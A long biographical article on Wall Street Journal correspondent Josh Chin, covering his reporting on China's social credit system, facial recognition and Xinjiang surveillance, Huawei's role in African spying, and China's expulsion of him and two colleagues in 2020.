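# Josh Chin: Wall Street Journal correspondent on China and its surveillance state

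## Who is Josh Chin, and how did he come to report from China?

Josh Chin is an American journalist who has covered China for most of his working life, chiefly for the Wall Street Journal. He is best known for his work with his colleague Liza Lin. In 2017 they led an investigative series on the Chinese government's use of cameras, artificial intelligence and personal data to watch its population, and in 2022 they published the book *Surveillance State*. China expelled Chin and two other Journal reporters in February 2020, shortly after the paper had made him deputy bureau chief, its second-ranking editor in the country.

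Much of the surveillance reporting concerns Xinjiang, in China's far northwest, where the authorities built their most intensive systems. Those systems most affected the region's Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people. Chin and Lin came to the subject through facial recognition, software that identifies a person by comparing a camera image with stored photographs. By then Chin had been writing about China for a decade or more, mostly on other subjects.

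### Education and early work

Barboza (2022), in *Josh Chin & Liza Lin on How China Developed its 'All-Seeing' Surveillance State*, reports that Chin was born in Salt Lake City, Utah, and was 45 in September 2022, so he was born in 1976 or 1977. Roush (2024), in *WSJ taps Chin as senior global correspondent*, a short notice on the trade site Talking Biz News, lists a bachelor's degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing and a master's from the University of California, Berkeley. That notice is the only source for the Tsinghua degree, and there is a fairly good explanation of how it might be a mistake.

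Zhaohua Li is probably Josh Chin's Chinese name. China Digital Times' *Zhaohua Li*, an undated contributor's biography, describes an American-born independent journalist in Beijing who had written for the Christian Science Monitor, the San Francisco Chronicle and Frommer's guidebooks, and was then studying Chinese at Tsinghua on a Blakemore-Freeman fellowship. The same name appears in the web address of Telum Media's *Josh Chin relocates to Taipei*, a notice about one of his later moves, and Goodreads' *Josh Chin* lists Frommer's guides to China and Beijing from 2003 and 2004 among his books. If Li and Chin are the same man, he was at Tsinghua as a language fellow. He could also have taken a first degree there, but one line in a trade notice is weak evidence for that, and the claim seems more likely to have come from the fellowship.

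He was writing about China in his mid-twenties, as the guidebooks show. He seems to have settled there a few years later, around 2007. China Law & Policy's *U.S.-China Journalist Visa War* (2020) says he started as a freelancer and had lived in China for 13 years by February 2020. He also covered subjects outside China in those years. Asia Society's *Our Fellows* mentions his reporting on North Korean refugees in Manchuria and on strip mining in southern India.

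The Asia Society, a New York institution that promotes ties between the United States and Asia, also gave him one of his first steady jobs. Its Center on U.S.-China Relations was making the China Boom Project, a video oral history for which it asked people who had taken part in China's economic boom, or watched it closely, a single question: why had it happened? Jing Daily's *An Asia Society Center on US-China Relations Production* gives the number of interviewees as 100 and dates the first interviews to April 2008. The interviewees included the artist Ai Weiwei and the chief executive of the internet company Alibaba. Asia Society's *About the project* credits Chin as field producer, a title that normally means arranging and recording interviews on location.

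In 2009 he was writing from Beijing for GlobalPost, an American website for foreign news. The World's *Josh Chin* lists his articles from this period, including one on a new tower that caught fire during a fireworks display, several on Chinese rock music, and one on students who preferred shopping to revolution twenty years after the Tiananmen protests. After deadly riots in Xinjiang that July, Chin told readers to "follow the money", and the article's summary attributes the unrest more to economics than to Islam. He wrote it eight years before the surveillance series, when he was interested in who had profited from the region's growth.

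### When he joined the Journal

Published accounts differ on when Chin started at the Journal. According to the notes for the 2017 Sinica Podcast episode *Gillian Wong and Josh Chin on journalism*, he had covered China for the paper since 2007. But the same notes place his Asia Society fellowship before the Journal, and the China Boom interviews didn't start until 2008. The GlobalPost articles from 2009 also suggest that he joined the paper later.

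Chin was working for the Journal by March 2011. ChinaFile's *The Exercise of Power*, the notes for an episode that month of the same programme, a weekly discussion of Chinese current affairs, introduces him as the Journal's China correspondent, making his first appearance on the show. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Book Launch* (2022) credits him with more than fifteen years of reporting on China, "the last ten" for the Journal. That "ten" can't be taken literally, because ten years before September 2022 is a year and a half too late. The biography from New America, a Washington think tank that made him a fellow in 2020, says he had covered China for the Journal for "more than a decade" by then, which suggests he started closer to 2010.

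Most likely, he began reporting from China around 2007 and joined the Journal around 2010, and someone writing podcast notes confused the two dates. He may have freelanced for the paper earlier, which would make the 2007 date more accurate than it seems.

| Date | Post or work | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2004 | Frommer's guides to China and Beijing | Goodreads |
| About 2007 | Begins 13 years of living in China | China Law & Policy |
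| 2008 onwards | Field producer, China Boom Project | Asia Society |
| 2009 | Writes for GlobalPost from Beijing | The World |
| By March 2011 | China correspondent, Wall Street Journal | ChinaFile |
| Early 2010s | Editor of the Journal's China blog | Asia Society |
| Shortly before February 2020 | Deputy bureau chief, China | China Law & Policy |

### What he covered before surveillance

At the Journal, Chin worked in video as well as print and edited China Real Time Report, the paper's blog about the country. According to the Asia Society, he also reported on Chinese social media, law and the environment. *Josh Chin*, his guest page at the Californian radio station KCRW, lists human rights instead of the environment. In August 2011 he went on a podcast to discuss Dalian, a coastal city where residents had demonstrated against a petrochemical plant they thought unsafe. According to the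 summary in ChinaFile's *Not in My Backyard*, the mayor apparently gave in and agreed to move the plant.

ChinaFile, the Asia Society's online magazine, keeps a selection of his articles that shows his range. The lighter ones include two from early 2013, about a retired farmer who had become a fashion model and a political adviser who wrecked a gate at Kunming airport after missing his flight. Throughout the period he also covered the state's treatment of its critics. He reported on the blind activist Chen Guangcheng leaving for the United States in May 2012, the rights advocate Xu Zhiyong speaking on video from a detention centre in 2013 and receiving a four-year sentence in January 2014, and the June 2017 trial of a man who had spent years documenting labour unrest. In April 2013 he wrote about the hacking group that the security company Mandiant had traced to the Chinese army.

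Chin's earlier subjects make his later turn to state surveillance look less abrupt. He had covered the Chinese internet and the prosecution of dissidents, so he was already writing about how the Communist Party handles information and opponents, and state surveillance involves both. A 2016 article on the social credit system, written with the journalist Gillian Wong, connected this earlier work to his reporting on surveillance. The system consists of government programmes that record the conduct of people and companies and reward or punish them for it.

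Chin and Wong, by then the Associated Press's news director for Greater China, discussed on the podcast in 2017 how working conditions for reporters had changed, and how being at least partly of Chinese descent complicated their work and sometimes helped it. Melissa Chan, who reported from Beijing for Al Jazeera English until 2012, is blunter about the complications. In *Reporting From China* (Chan, 2017), she recalls officials telling her that she should know better, "as a Chinese", than to make the country look bad.

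In 2022 Chin told Barboza that he and a colleague once got lost on a dirt road in the Xinjiang desert, where police cars boxed them in and armed officers questioned them. The officers said cameras had spotted the car and sent an alert. Reporters usually get no explanation, he said. When police visit a source after an interview, the cause might be a tapped phone or a neighbour who informed. Chin thought this uncertainty helps the state, because people who might be watched at any moment start to police themselves.

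### The press card and the visa

The accreditation system arguably also encourages foreign correspondents to police themselves. Throughout Chin's years at the Journal, a decree of October 2008 set the procedure. It appears in English in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China Concerning Reporting Activities* (2008). A newspaper first needs the foreign ministry's approval to open a permanent bureau, then approval for each journalist it wants to station there. Within seven working days of arriving, the journalist registers with the ministry and collects a press card. Only then can he or she apply to the police for a residence permit.

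Foreign correspondents need a press card to report legally in China. The State Council's official guide, *Applying for and changing Certificate for Permanent Office of Foreign Media Organization* (2014), tells them to carry the card and show it whenever they report. The police may order foreigners who report without valid accreditation to stop. Chinese citizens can work for a foreign bureau only in "auxiliary" roles, and the bureau has to hire them through agencies that the authorities designate.

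A press card normally lasts a year, and a journalist who applies late for the next one loses resident correspondent status. If the ministry cancels a card, the visa expires ten days later. The ministry can also revoke the card or the visa in "serious cases" of rule-breaking. One rule requires foreign journalists to report "objectively and impartially", which gives officials a good deal of discretion over what counts as a violation.

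Officials seem to have learned only gradually how they could use the renewal date. Chan had been through the process four times before November 2011, when the ministry held back her new card. It objected to a documentary on forced labour in Chinese prisons, which a team in London had made without her. In late December it gave her a card that would expire at the end of February. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of China could not recall a resident correspondent getting a short-term card in that way. She then received a one-month card but no further renewal, and had to leave in 2012. By her account, she was the first foreign reporter China had forced out this way in 14 years.

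For the ministry, one advantage of a short-term card over expulsion is that the reporter stays in the country and has a reason to be careful. Chan kept filing human-rights stories during her last month and has since written that this was not the best idea, given the state of her visa. Her best guess is that officials meant her case as a warning to everyone else, but they never gave her a clear explanation.

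China then turned to larger news organisations. In 2012 David Barboza, who would interview Chin a decade later, published an investigation in the New York Times into the wealth of the family of Wen Jiabao, then premier. China gave the paper no new visas for three years afterwards, Chan writes. At the end of 2013 the authorities kept Times and Bloomberg reporters waiting until the last moment for renewals. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of China (2015) reported that the following year went more smoothly, but still accused the authorities of using renewals "in a political manner". The club received 126 replies to its annual visa survey, which it had sent to 216 members, according to *How China uses J-visas to punish international media for critical coverage*, an article from the Committee to Protect Journalists.

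So the pressure came and went with particular stories and outlets, at least until 2019. *Control Halt Delete* (2020), a report by the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China, gives much worse figures for that year. At least 12 correspondents received credentials valid for six months or less, up from five the year before. Of those who answered the survey, 22 percent had trouble renewing, up from 13 percent, and nearly all of them blamed their reporting. The survey relies on members' own accounts, and people with a grievance are perhaps more likely to respond, but the count of short-term credentials does not depend much on opinion.

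Waiting for paperwork is itself a burden. According to the official guide, a first press card takes three working days. Frédéric Lemaître of Le Monde waited a month for his in 2019, and it came the day after the French embassy contacted the ministry. Correspondents must then hand over their passports while the police process their residence permits, and they cannot leave the country during that time. Bill Birtles of Australia's ABC missed an assignment in Hong Kong for this reason. Reporters on three-month cards go through this process several times a year.

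That August, China refused to renew the credentials of Chun Han Wong, a Journal correspondent, and he had to leave. An unnamed bureau chief at another English-language organisation told the club that foreign ministry officials now spoke openly of "red lines", most often Xinjiang, Hong Kong and anything about China's leader, Xi Jinping. Xinjiang was the hardest place to work. Of the journalists who went there in 2019, 84 percent noticed people following them and 44 percent were forced or pressured to delete photographs or other data. After the trip, the foreign ministry, which would decide on their next press cards, summoned a third of them to a meeting.

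## What did his reporting on Chinese surveillance find?

In late November 2016, Chin and Gillian Wong published an article on how far local governments had got with the Communist Party's planned social credit system, which the headline called "a credit rating for everything". Lui (2016) summarised the main findings for Fortune magazine in *China's New Way of Controlling Society Will Grade You on Behavior*. More than 30 local governments, including Hangzhou's, were starting to compile digital records of how people behaved. Jaywalking or dodging a fare could lower a person's score, and a low score might later count against them when they wanted a loan. Supporters hoped to add online behaviour and to have a national system by 2020. Chin and Wong reported that, for the time being, the pilots were not connected to one another and used only data that was already public.

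The description of the pilots has proved more accurate than the forecast. Drinhausen and Brussee (2021) concluded in *China's Social Credit System in 2021* that individuals would not receive a single score, and that the original plan had never included one. Officials had mostly been building files on whether people and companies obeyed the law. According to a summary by MERICS, the German think tank that published the report, the pilots that used points to push people beyond their legal duties had either ended or become voluntary. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* counts 19 cities, out of about 330, with local systems that track behaviour and hand out rewards and punishments. Most of what people call social credit consists instead of court-style blacklists for serious violations, government financial credit reports, and commercial scores from technology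 companies.

The "everything" in the headline was wrong, at least as a prediction. Chin repeated the prediction in June 2017, when he and Liza Lin wrote that the government hoped to give every citizen a rating by 2020. Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, calls the score "more bogeyman than reality" and thinks people should worry about other kinds of surveillance instead. A Leiden University dissertation, *Trust is good, control is better*, describes how the Party's vision for the system often clashed with what officials managed to carry out, which suggests that reporters who relied on planning documents were likely to overstate what the system would do.

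A unified rating does seem to be coming for businesses. Lexis China's *State Council Issues Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System* (2026) describes an April 2026 plan to combine public and commercial assessments of companies. The national social credit law, though, is still a draft. The law firm CMS notes that in February 2026 the authorities again asked for comments on the list of permitted penalties and the catalogue of data that agencies may collect.

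### SenseTime and the facial recognition article

Lin, who was born in Singapore and has described herself as always having been a corporate reporter, came to surveillance while covering startups for the Journal in 2017. She told Barboza that she was following investors' money, which was pouring into AI, much of it into facial recognition. SenseTime, which was raising a lot of that money, invited her to its Beijing office, and Chin went too.

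Employees at SenseTime's office scanned their faces to get through the door. Inside, a wall-sized screen showed the street outside, and software drew a box around every passer-by and vehicle and added a label such as "red shirt" or "green Toyota". SenseTime's staff said social media companies were buying the technology, then mentioned that police were buying it too, to catch suspects in cities such as Chongqing and Hangzhou. Lin said she and Chin realised then that the story was much bigger than they had expected.

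Madan's *China's State Is Reading Its Citizens' Faces*, a repost of their June 2017 article, explains how the software works. It measures features of a face, such as the distance between the eyes, and turns the measurements into a template to compare with others in a database. Early programs could only compare two photographs taken in fairly ideal conditions. Deep learning, in which software picks out patterns for itself, made it possible to match faces that were turned sideways, smiling or older than in the stored picture. China also had plenty of stored pictures, because every citizen must have a photo ID by the age of 16 and the government keeps the images in a central database.

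Chin and Lin found that several dozen police agencies were testing or using such systems. At least five cities used them on jaywalkers. Gan Liping, a cyclist who didn't make it across before the light turned red, saw her face appear on two screens above the street with text identifying her as a repeat offender. In Fuzhou, the authorities published offenders' names and said they had told some offenders' employers.

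A Protestant pastor in Wenzhou, where cameras had gone up in and around churches, said local officials had told him that the video went to police headquarters. He assumed the cameras could recognise faces, but he didn't know, and the police declined to comment. He expected Party members and business owners to stop coming. Chin and Lin also reported a case few people would object to, in which a man kidnapped at six found his family after the internet company Baidu's software matched two of his childhood photographs.

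The reporting offers strong evidence that police were buying the technology but weaker evidence that it worked, because most of the latter came from the sellers. Xu Li, a co-founder of SenseTime, said two of its systems in Chongqing had identified 69 criminal suspects in 40 days. In a letter he provided, the local police credited the technology with 14 detentions. SenseTime's competitor Megvii and other firms counted more than 60 detentions over a month in Hangzhou, around the G20 summit of 2016. Neither tally includes how often the software picked out the wrong person. Police in both cities did not respond to the reporters, and the national ministries declined to comment or did not return calls.

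The Journal's headline called the surveillance state "all-seeing", a stronger claim than the article made. Chin and Lin gave an industry estimate of 176 million cameras in China, against about 50 million in the United States, but nobody knew how many of them could recognise faces. They also quoted Anil Jain, a biometrics researcher at Michigan State University, who thought that tracking everyone everywhere was still a long way off. ChinaFile later published an analysis that rejected the stronger claim outright and warned against mistaking official rhetoric for results. Lin now uses "all-seeing" in a narrower sense. She told Barboza that outside Xinjiang, police can easily retrace a person's steps after something has happened, but she doesn't think they can generally predict it.

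### Twelve days in Xinjiang

The Xinjiang story began when a friend of one of the Journal's Hong Kong editors came back from the region talking about checkpoints with iris scanners. A few reports had also mentioned re-education camps, where Chinese authorities held Uyghurs and other Muslims without trial. Officials called them training centres, and Chin said everyone was referring to them as schools at the time. He and the videographer Clément Bürge went to investigate in October 2017. They rented a car and drove in from neighbouring Gansu province because they thought the authorities might spot them at an airport.

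Much of the material came from the drive. Stare Into The Lights My Pretties' *12 Days In Xinjiang*, a partial repost of the article, describes a checkpoint at Xingxing Gorge, a pass on the old Silk Road, where police ordered the two men out of the car and asked why they had come. The police sent other drivers, mostly people who weren't Han Chinese, through electronic gates that scanned their faces and identity cards. At the entrance to the city of Hami, the reporters had to wait in front of a bank of screens showing video from nearby cameras.

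On a road trip, Chin could see what equipment the police had and whom they stopped, but not what happened to the data. Back in Beijing, he looked for somebody who had watched the system being built and could talk about it. He told Kuo in *The age of state surveillance*, a Sinica Podcast interview, that Tahir Hamut may have been the only such person he could find. Hamut, a respected Uyghur poet and film-maker, had been a student leader in the 1989 protests and had recently escaped to the United States. Uyghur activists put them in touch. At first Hamut wouldn't let the Journal use his name because he feared for his relatives, but he decided the story would be more powerful with it.

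Tahir Hamut, who also writes as Tahir Hamut Izgil, recalls in *One by One, My Friends Were Sent to the Camps* that he was driving with his family when a woman rang from the neighbourhood committee, the lowest level of Party administration. She said the police were collecting fingerprints from anyone who had been abroad. He and his wife, Marhaba, had already given theirs many times. *Dystopia on the Doorstep*, the introduction to Chin and Lin's book, describes the afternoon they then spent in a windowless basement. Officers took their blood, then had them read aloud from a Uyghur newspaper to record their voices, took their fingerprints, and finally scanned their faces in three dimensions so that cameras could recognise them more easily.

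Around that time Hamut was hearing that people were being sent away to "school". After police took one of his closest friends, he began sleeping with clothes beside the bed, because he had heard of people being led away in their underwear.

He also brought out a document, which is stronger evidence than any single memory. It was a blank form that every resident of Xinjiang had to complete, asking how often they prayed, where, and whom they knew abroad. *Population Data Collection Forms*, an archive page at the University of British Columbia, lists the form's nine parts, which include religious practices, passport use and "information regarding stability". The answers went into the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police database that assigned each person a threat level. This is predictive policing, the use of data to flag people as likely offenders before any offence. Human Rights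 Watch has since said that the platform and checkpoints work together as a series of filters. Depending on the threat the authorities perceive, a person might be stopped from leaving town or entering public places, or be sent to a camp.

Later interviews support Hamut's description of the police station. Nearly all the former detainees who spoke to Amnesty International for its *Medical examinations and biometric data collection* said officials had taken their biometric data, usually photographs, fingerprints, an iris scan and a voice recording. Former detainees also described having blood samples taken. Their accounts differ a little from Hamut's, as one would expect from different police stations, but the basic procedure is the same.

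Megha Rajagopalan of BuzzFeed News published the story on 17 October 2017, before Chin and Bürge did in the Journal on 19 December, according to the dates in Amnesty International's *The omnipresent surveillance state*. Chin said BuzzFeed "beat us to the punch" and that Rajagopalan deserved proper respect for it. The anthropologist Darren Byler, who interviewed Chin for *Surveillance State* (Byler 2023), also credits Gerry Shih and others with shaping the world's understanding of Xinjiang in this period. Rajagopalan also obtained a response from the foreign ministry. In UHRP's *This Is What A 21st-Century Police State Really Looks Like*, a repost of her article, the spokesman Lu Kang says that people in Xinjiang live happily and peacefully, and that the ministry had "never heard about" the measures.

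Chin thought the two stories together began to connect the surveillance with the camps. He then reported on the demolition of Uyghur neighbourhoods, and by 2019 he was also looking at what Chinese companies were doing for governments abroad.

### Huawei in Uganda and Zambia

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, sells police forces cameras, networks and software as what it calls a Safe City system. In 2019 it claimed to have installed the system in 700 cities. *Huawei Technicians Helped African Governments Spy on Political Opponents* (Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin, 2019) reported that Huawei employees had also taken part in government spying in at least two countries. Chin was the third of three reporters named on the article. It drew on classified documents and interviews with more than a dozen senior security officials who worked with Huawei.

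Uganda's president made the first approach to China, according to Parkinson and colleagues. In spring 2017, Yoweri Museveni faced protests over his plan to abolish the presidential age limit, and told his police chief, Kale Kayihura, to ask the Chinese government for help expanding digital surveillance. Huawei was already well placed, having given Uganda 20 cameras in 2014 and become the government's sole communications partner in 2015. By May 2017 dozens of Ugandan officers were in Beijing for training. Chu Maoming, a senior official at the Chinese embassy in Uganda, went with them to the Ministry of Public Security, where they saw what Chinese police could do. He then flew with them to Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen and sat in on the meetings.

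Huawei executives suggested that the Ugandans look at Algeria's surveillance system, and a team went there in September. A member of the team said they had discussed hacking opposition figures. In May 2018 Museveni signed a $126 million deal for a Safe City system. A loan from Standard Chartered Bank financed most of it.

That December, Ugandan intelligence officers were listening to phone calls by Bobi Wine, a pop star and member of parliament who had become Museveni's most troublesome opponent. Wine seemed to be inviting politicians to speak at a concert, but he used street slang that the officers couldn't follow. Under a presidential order to get into his encrypted messages, they tried for days with spyware. Then they asked Huawei technicians who worked in the same building, who got in within two days. In a WhatsApp group the officers found the names of 11 lawmakers whom Wine planned to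 slip into the programme. Hundreds of police, who Wine said "knew everything about the event", descended on the venue and arrested dozens of people.

One official showed the reporters screenshots of the chat, so somebody had certainly got into it. The evidence that Huawei's employees did so comes from the security officials and from internal police documents that name the engineers. The officials might have had reasons to shift responsibility onto foreigners, but one of them said the operation would have been impossible without Huawei's people, which would be an odd thing for a security service to admit if it weren't true. The spyware was modelled on the Israeli product Pegasus and was not Huawei's own. The Journal corrected an early version of the article that wrongly implied it was Pegasus itself.

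The Zambian case has better public evidence. Officials there said two Huawei experts helped locate bloggers who ran an opposition news site, and stayed in contact with the police who went to arrest them. The ruling party had boasted on Facebook in April 2019 that officers and "Chinese experts at Huawei" had tracked the bloggers down. Its spokesman told the Journal on the record that the telecoms regulator worked with Huawei to combat what he called fake news.

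Huawei completely rejected the allegations. It said an internal investigation had cleared its employees, and that it had "neither the contracts, nor the capabilities" for such work. It also denied ever selling Safe City systems in Zambia or Algeria. Uganda's government spokesman confirmed that Huawei technicians worked with the police and intelligence agencies but would not discuss intercepted messages. China's foreign ministry said calling such projects surveillance "smacks of ulterior motives". A month later, DW's *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (2019) reported that both African governments had denied the accusations, which seems to conflict with what the Zambian party spokesman had said.

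The reporters said they had no evidence that anyone was spying for Beijing, that Huawei's executives in China knew what the technicians were doing, or that anything special about Huawei's network made their actions possible. Chin has since kept to the last point, telling Byler that what set China apart in Uganda was its sales approach.

His later descriptions of the sale don't quite match the article, however:

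| | The 2019 article | Chin in later interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Free cameras | 20, given in 2014 | "Just a few", around 2015 (Kuo) |
| Police trip to China | By May 2017 | 2018 (Barboza) |
| Diplomat involved | Chu Maoming, an embassy official | The ambassador, as "auxiliary salesman" (Kuo) |
| Bidders | Two Chinese companies | Huawei and Genetec, a Canadian firm (Byler) |

The article is probably the better guide to the dates, since Chin was speaking from memory years later, but not necessarily to the rival bid. Uganda had classified the bidding, and Chin mentioned a Canadian competitor in more than one interview, so he may well have learned of it while researching the book. If Uganda was choosing between Chinese and Canadian suppliers, it looks less like a captive customer, and the embassy's help would have mattered more. When Kuo asked whether China was pushing the technology or other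 governments were seeking it out, Chin said both.

### The awards

The 2017 series, "China's Surveillance State", won the Gerald Loeb Award for international reporting, one of the main American prizes for business journalism, in June 2018. UCLA (2018) credits the series to thirteen people: Chin, Lin, Bürge, Elliot Bentley, Eva Dou, Wenxin Fan, Natasha Khan, Giulia Marchi, Jenny O'Grady, Jeremy Page, Tyler Paige, Charles Rollet and Dan Strumpf. The biography printed with Byler's interview says Chin led the team, but Chin told Barboza that he and Lin led the series together. Chin's account fits the work better. Lin found SenseTime and shared the byline on the facial recognition article, and Bürge travelled through Xinjiang with Chin and shared the byline on the Xinjiang article. UCLA does not list what the other ten did.

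Chin has also won two Human Rights Press Awards and an award from the Society of Publishers in Asia, but it is unclear which of his stories won them.

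## Why did China expel him in 2020, and where has he worked since?

Some of the last articles Chin wrote in China were about the new coronavirus. In early February 2020, according to China Law & Policy, he and his colleagues were reporting that Wuhan's hospitals had more patients than they could treat and its mortuaries could not keep up with the dead. China's official reason for expelling him was a headline in a part of the paper he didn't work for.

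On 3 February the Journal's opinion section ran a column by Walter Russell Mead, a professor at Bard College, headlined "China Is the Real Sick Man of Asia". Mead wrote mainly about what the outbreak might do to China's economy and financial markets. He also called the Wuhan city government "secretive and self-serving" and the country's initial response "less than impressive", as quoted in DW's *China expels 3 Wall Street Journal reporters* (2020). Chinese officials later complained about the text as well, but most of the trouble came from the headline, which Mead hadn't written. On 8 February he suggested on Twitter that people raise it with the editors.

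### Why the headline offended

Foreigners called China the "sick man of Asia" at the end of the 19th century, when the Qing empire had lost a series of wars and feared that stronger powers would carve it up. Chinese history books call the period the "century of humiliation". Stephen Platt, a historian of modern China, says in The New York Times' *Inside The Wall Street Journal, Tensions Rise Over 'Sick Man' China Headline* (2020) that the phrase is insulting because it implies that nothing has changed since. The Journal's editorial writers replied that American readers would think of the Ottoman Empire, the "sick man of Europe". But they conceded, in a passage quoted in The American Spectator's *Three Cheers for the Wall Street Journal*, that thoughtful people had told them how insensitive the phrase sounded to Chinese people.

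Chin thought the headline was "tasteless" as soon as he saw it. He told Mike Chinoy, a former CNN Beijing bureau chief who compiled an oral history of American reporting from China, that the Journal's reporters and researchers kept meeting sources who brought it up, some of them very angry. The state-run tabloid Global Times wrote about it, and then the foreign ministry took it up. By Chin's account in *Expulsion!* (Chinoy, 2023), the authorities were clearly using the headline to put pressure on the Journal, but a lot of the anger was real. China blocks the Journal's website, so most people there would have heard about the headline from state media, but they could still be sincerely offended by it.

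Chin could not have stopped the headline, because the Journal's news and opinion sections have separate staffs and editors. On 20 February, 53 reporters and editors, most of them in China and Hong Kong, asked the company's top executives to consider correcting the headline and apologising to anyone it had offended. Chin and the two colleagues China had expelled with him the day before all signed. The staff wrote that they objected to "the mistaken choice of a headline", that their complaint had nothing to do with editorial independence, and that people at the paper had raised concerns before the expulsions.

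Jonathan Cheng, the China bureau chief, forwarded the letter with a note saying that the executives' handling of the matter was "essential to the future of our presence in China". The New York Times reported that he did not sign the letter, but a Washington Post report, reprinted in The Nation (Thailand) as *Wall Street Journal reporters protest headline* (2020), treats him as its author.

The publisher, William Lewis, had already said that he regretted the "upset and concern" the headline had caused, but he did not apologise for it. Susan Shirk, a China scholar and former State Department official, made a reasonable case against apologising. She pointed out that Beijing often forces foreign organisations to apologise, and thought that its demand gave the paper a reason not to. The staff argued, in effect, that the headline was a mistake regardless of who complained about it. They were probably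 right, but by 20 February an apology would also have looked like an attempt to get the expulsions reversed.

### The expulsion

The foreign ministry asked for a public apology on 10 February and added, "We reserve the right to take further measures." The Journal didn't apologise. On 18 February, the US State Department designated five Chinese state media organisations as foreign missions: Xinhua, China Global Television Network, China Radio International, the People's Daily and China Daily. The designation put them under rules similar to those for embassies. Wu (2020), in *China revokes three Wall Street Journal reporters' credentials*, explains that they would have to register their employees and their American property with the department.

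Within hours, on 19 February in Beijing, the ministry revoked the press cards of Chin and Chao Deng, who are American, and Philip Wen, who is Australian.

Chin was at the ministry when officials announced his expulsion. In Gaslit Nation's *Chinese Surveillance* (2023), a podcast interview, he said officials had called Cheng in for a meeting and Cheng had asked him to come along. Officials made Chin wait outside. When Cheng came out looking pale, Chin jokingly asked whether they had kicked him out. Cheng said no, they had kicked out Chin and two others. China Law & Policy adds that the two men had expected to discuss a colleague's expiring visa and had hoped to talk officials out of delaying its renewal. Chin's own visa was still valid.

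He then had to call Deng, who was in Wuhan and had just interviewed one of the earliest known Covid patients. She was still excited about the interview when he told her, "They dropped a nuclear bomb on us."

The three had five days to leave. Chin decided not to see his Chinese friends, some of whom he had known for most of his life, because he was in the news and a visit might put them at risk. He wrote to them instead and went to a few favourite restaurants. He and Wen flew out on 24 February. Deng couldn't leave because Wuhan was under lockdown, but the ministry ordered her to stop reporting.

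China had last expelled a foreign correspondent outright in 1998, according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China. The club counted nine journalists whom the authorities had forced out since 2013, usually by not renewing their papers (Hong Kong Free Press, 2020). Revoking three valid press cards at once, all from one news organisation, was a much more public step. The Journal's report, excerpted in AllSides' *China Expels Three Wall Street Journal Reporters* (2020), called it the first such case of the post-Mao era.

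### Was it really the headline?

Officials in Beijing have always said so, and the dates partly support them. The ministry threatened "further measures" more than a week before the American designation, so it didn't invent the grievance on 19 February as a pretext.

The headline does not explain why the ministry chose these three reporters, though. On 24 February, while Chin and Wen were on their way to the airport, journalists repeatedly put that question to the ministry's new spokesman, Zhao Lijian. According to the transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2020*, he replied that there was only one Wall Street Journal and it should answer for what it published. When one reporter asked whether the ministry had chosen them at random, Zhao said he had already been clear enough. Another asked which law they had broken, and he named the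 2008 decree on foreign journalists, but no particular article. The three were given five days to leave, though the decree allows ten.

Zhao's position is at least coherent. If the ministry meant to punish the company, it could do so by expelling any of its correspondents. But Zhao didn't give that explanation when he could have.

The second explanation is that China was retaliating for the designation and used the headline as an excuse. The China Project's *Beijing expels three Wall Street Journal reporters* takes this view, which explains the timing much better than a column that was already sixteen days old. One statement from the ministry comes close to supporting it. On 26 February Hua Chunying, the head of the ministry's information department, protested to a senior American diplomat about US support for the Journal and talk of measures against Chinese journalists. According to the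 ministry's summary, *Director-General of the Information Department of the Foreign Ministry Hua Chunying* (2020), she said American "provocation" had come first and China had defended itself afterwards. However, she was speaking about years of restrictions on Chinese media, so she did not quite admit that the expulsions were retaliation for the designation.

But some of the evidence suggests that China was targeting the newspaper rather than the United States, though the designation may have made officials readier to act. At the briefing where the ministry announced the expulsions, its spokesman Geng Shuang said China still "reserved the right to respond" to the designation, which suggests that it had not yet done so. When China openly retaliated in March, it cited the American restrictions and expelled only US citizens, whereas those expelled in February included an Australian.

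The three reporters' own reporting is the obvious third possible reason for the expulsions. South China Morning Post's *China expels three Wall Street Journal reporters over 'racist' commentary* notes that all of them had reported on Xinjiang. Chin had also worked on the Huawei investigation, and Deng was reporting from the centre of the epidemic. Wen and Chun Han Wong had written about an Australian investigation that touched on a cousin of Xi Jinping, and Wong had to leave China two months later. Officials accused Wong of "maliciously" tarnishing China, and Geng used much the same language in February about media that "maliciously slander and attack" the country. The China Project points out that Beijing uses this phrase for many kinds of unwelcome journalism, so Geng may have meant more than a headline.

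This is suggestive, but most of the Journal's China correspondents had probably published something the ministry disliked, and China expelled five more of them in March. Almost any three of them might have had a similar list of offending articles.

The Journal's editorial writers preferred a domestic explanation, that Beijing wanted to draw attention away from the virus. Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor whom the authorities had detained for warning colleagues about the disease, died on 6 February. His death set off public anger at the government and calls for free speech. The ministry demanded an apology from the Journal four days after his death, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The writer Eric Fish likewise suggested that stirring up anger at a foreign newspaper and then punishing it might help the Party at that moment.

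The evidence suggests that officials really resented the headline but also found it useful, and that the American designation determined when they acted on it. The three may well have been chosen because of their reporting, but there is less direct evidence for this than for the rest. Officials have never said who made the decision, or whether they had wanted any of the three gone beforehand.

We also can't know whether an apology would have prevented the expulsions. The Brown Daily Herald's *Journalists expelled by Chinese Foreign Ministry* quotes a ministry statement that the Journal had privately admitted it was wrong to publish the article. If that is true, a private admission wasn't enough to get the reporters' press cards back.

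### March 2020 and after

On the day of the expulsions, Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, said the correct response to an opinion was "to present counter arguments, not restrict speech". Less than two weeks later, on 2 March, his department limited the five Chinese state outlets to 100 Chinese employees in the United States. They had employed about 160, so they had to cut about 60.

China responded on 17 March with a much larger measure. It gave American citizens working for the Journal, the New York Times or the Washington Post ten days to return any press card due to expire in 2020. According to Amnesty International, the order also barred them from working as journalists in Hong Kong and Macau. Hong Kong had been the usual place to cover China from outside the mainland. The authorities also made some of the papers' Chinese staff resign. The New York Times lost three, including an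 office manager who handled its budget and was not involved in the journalism.

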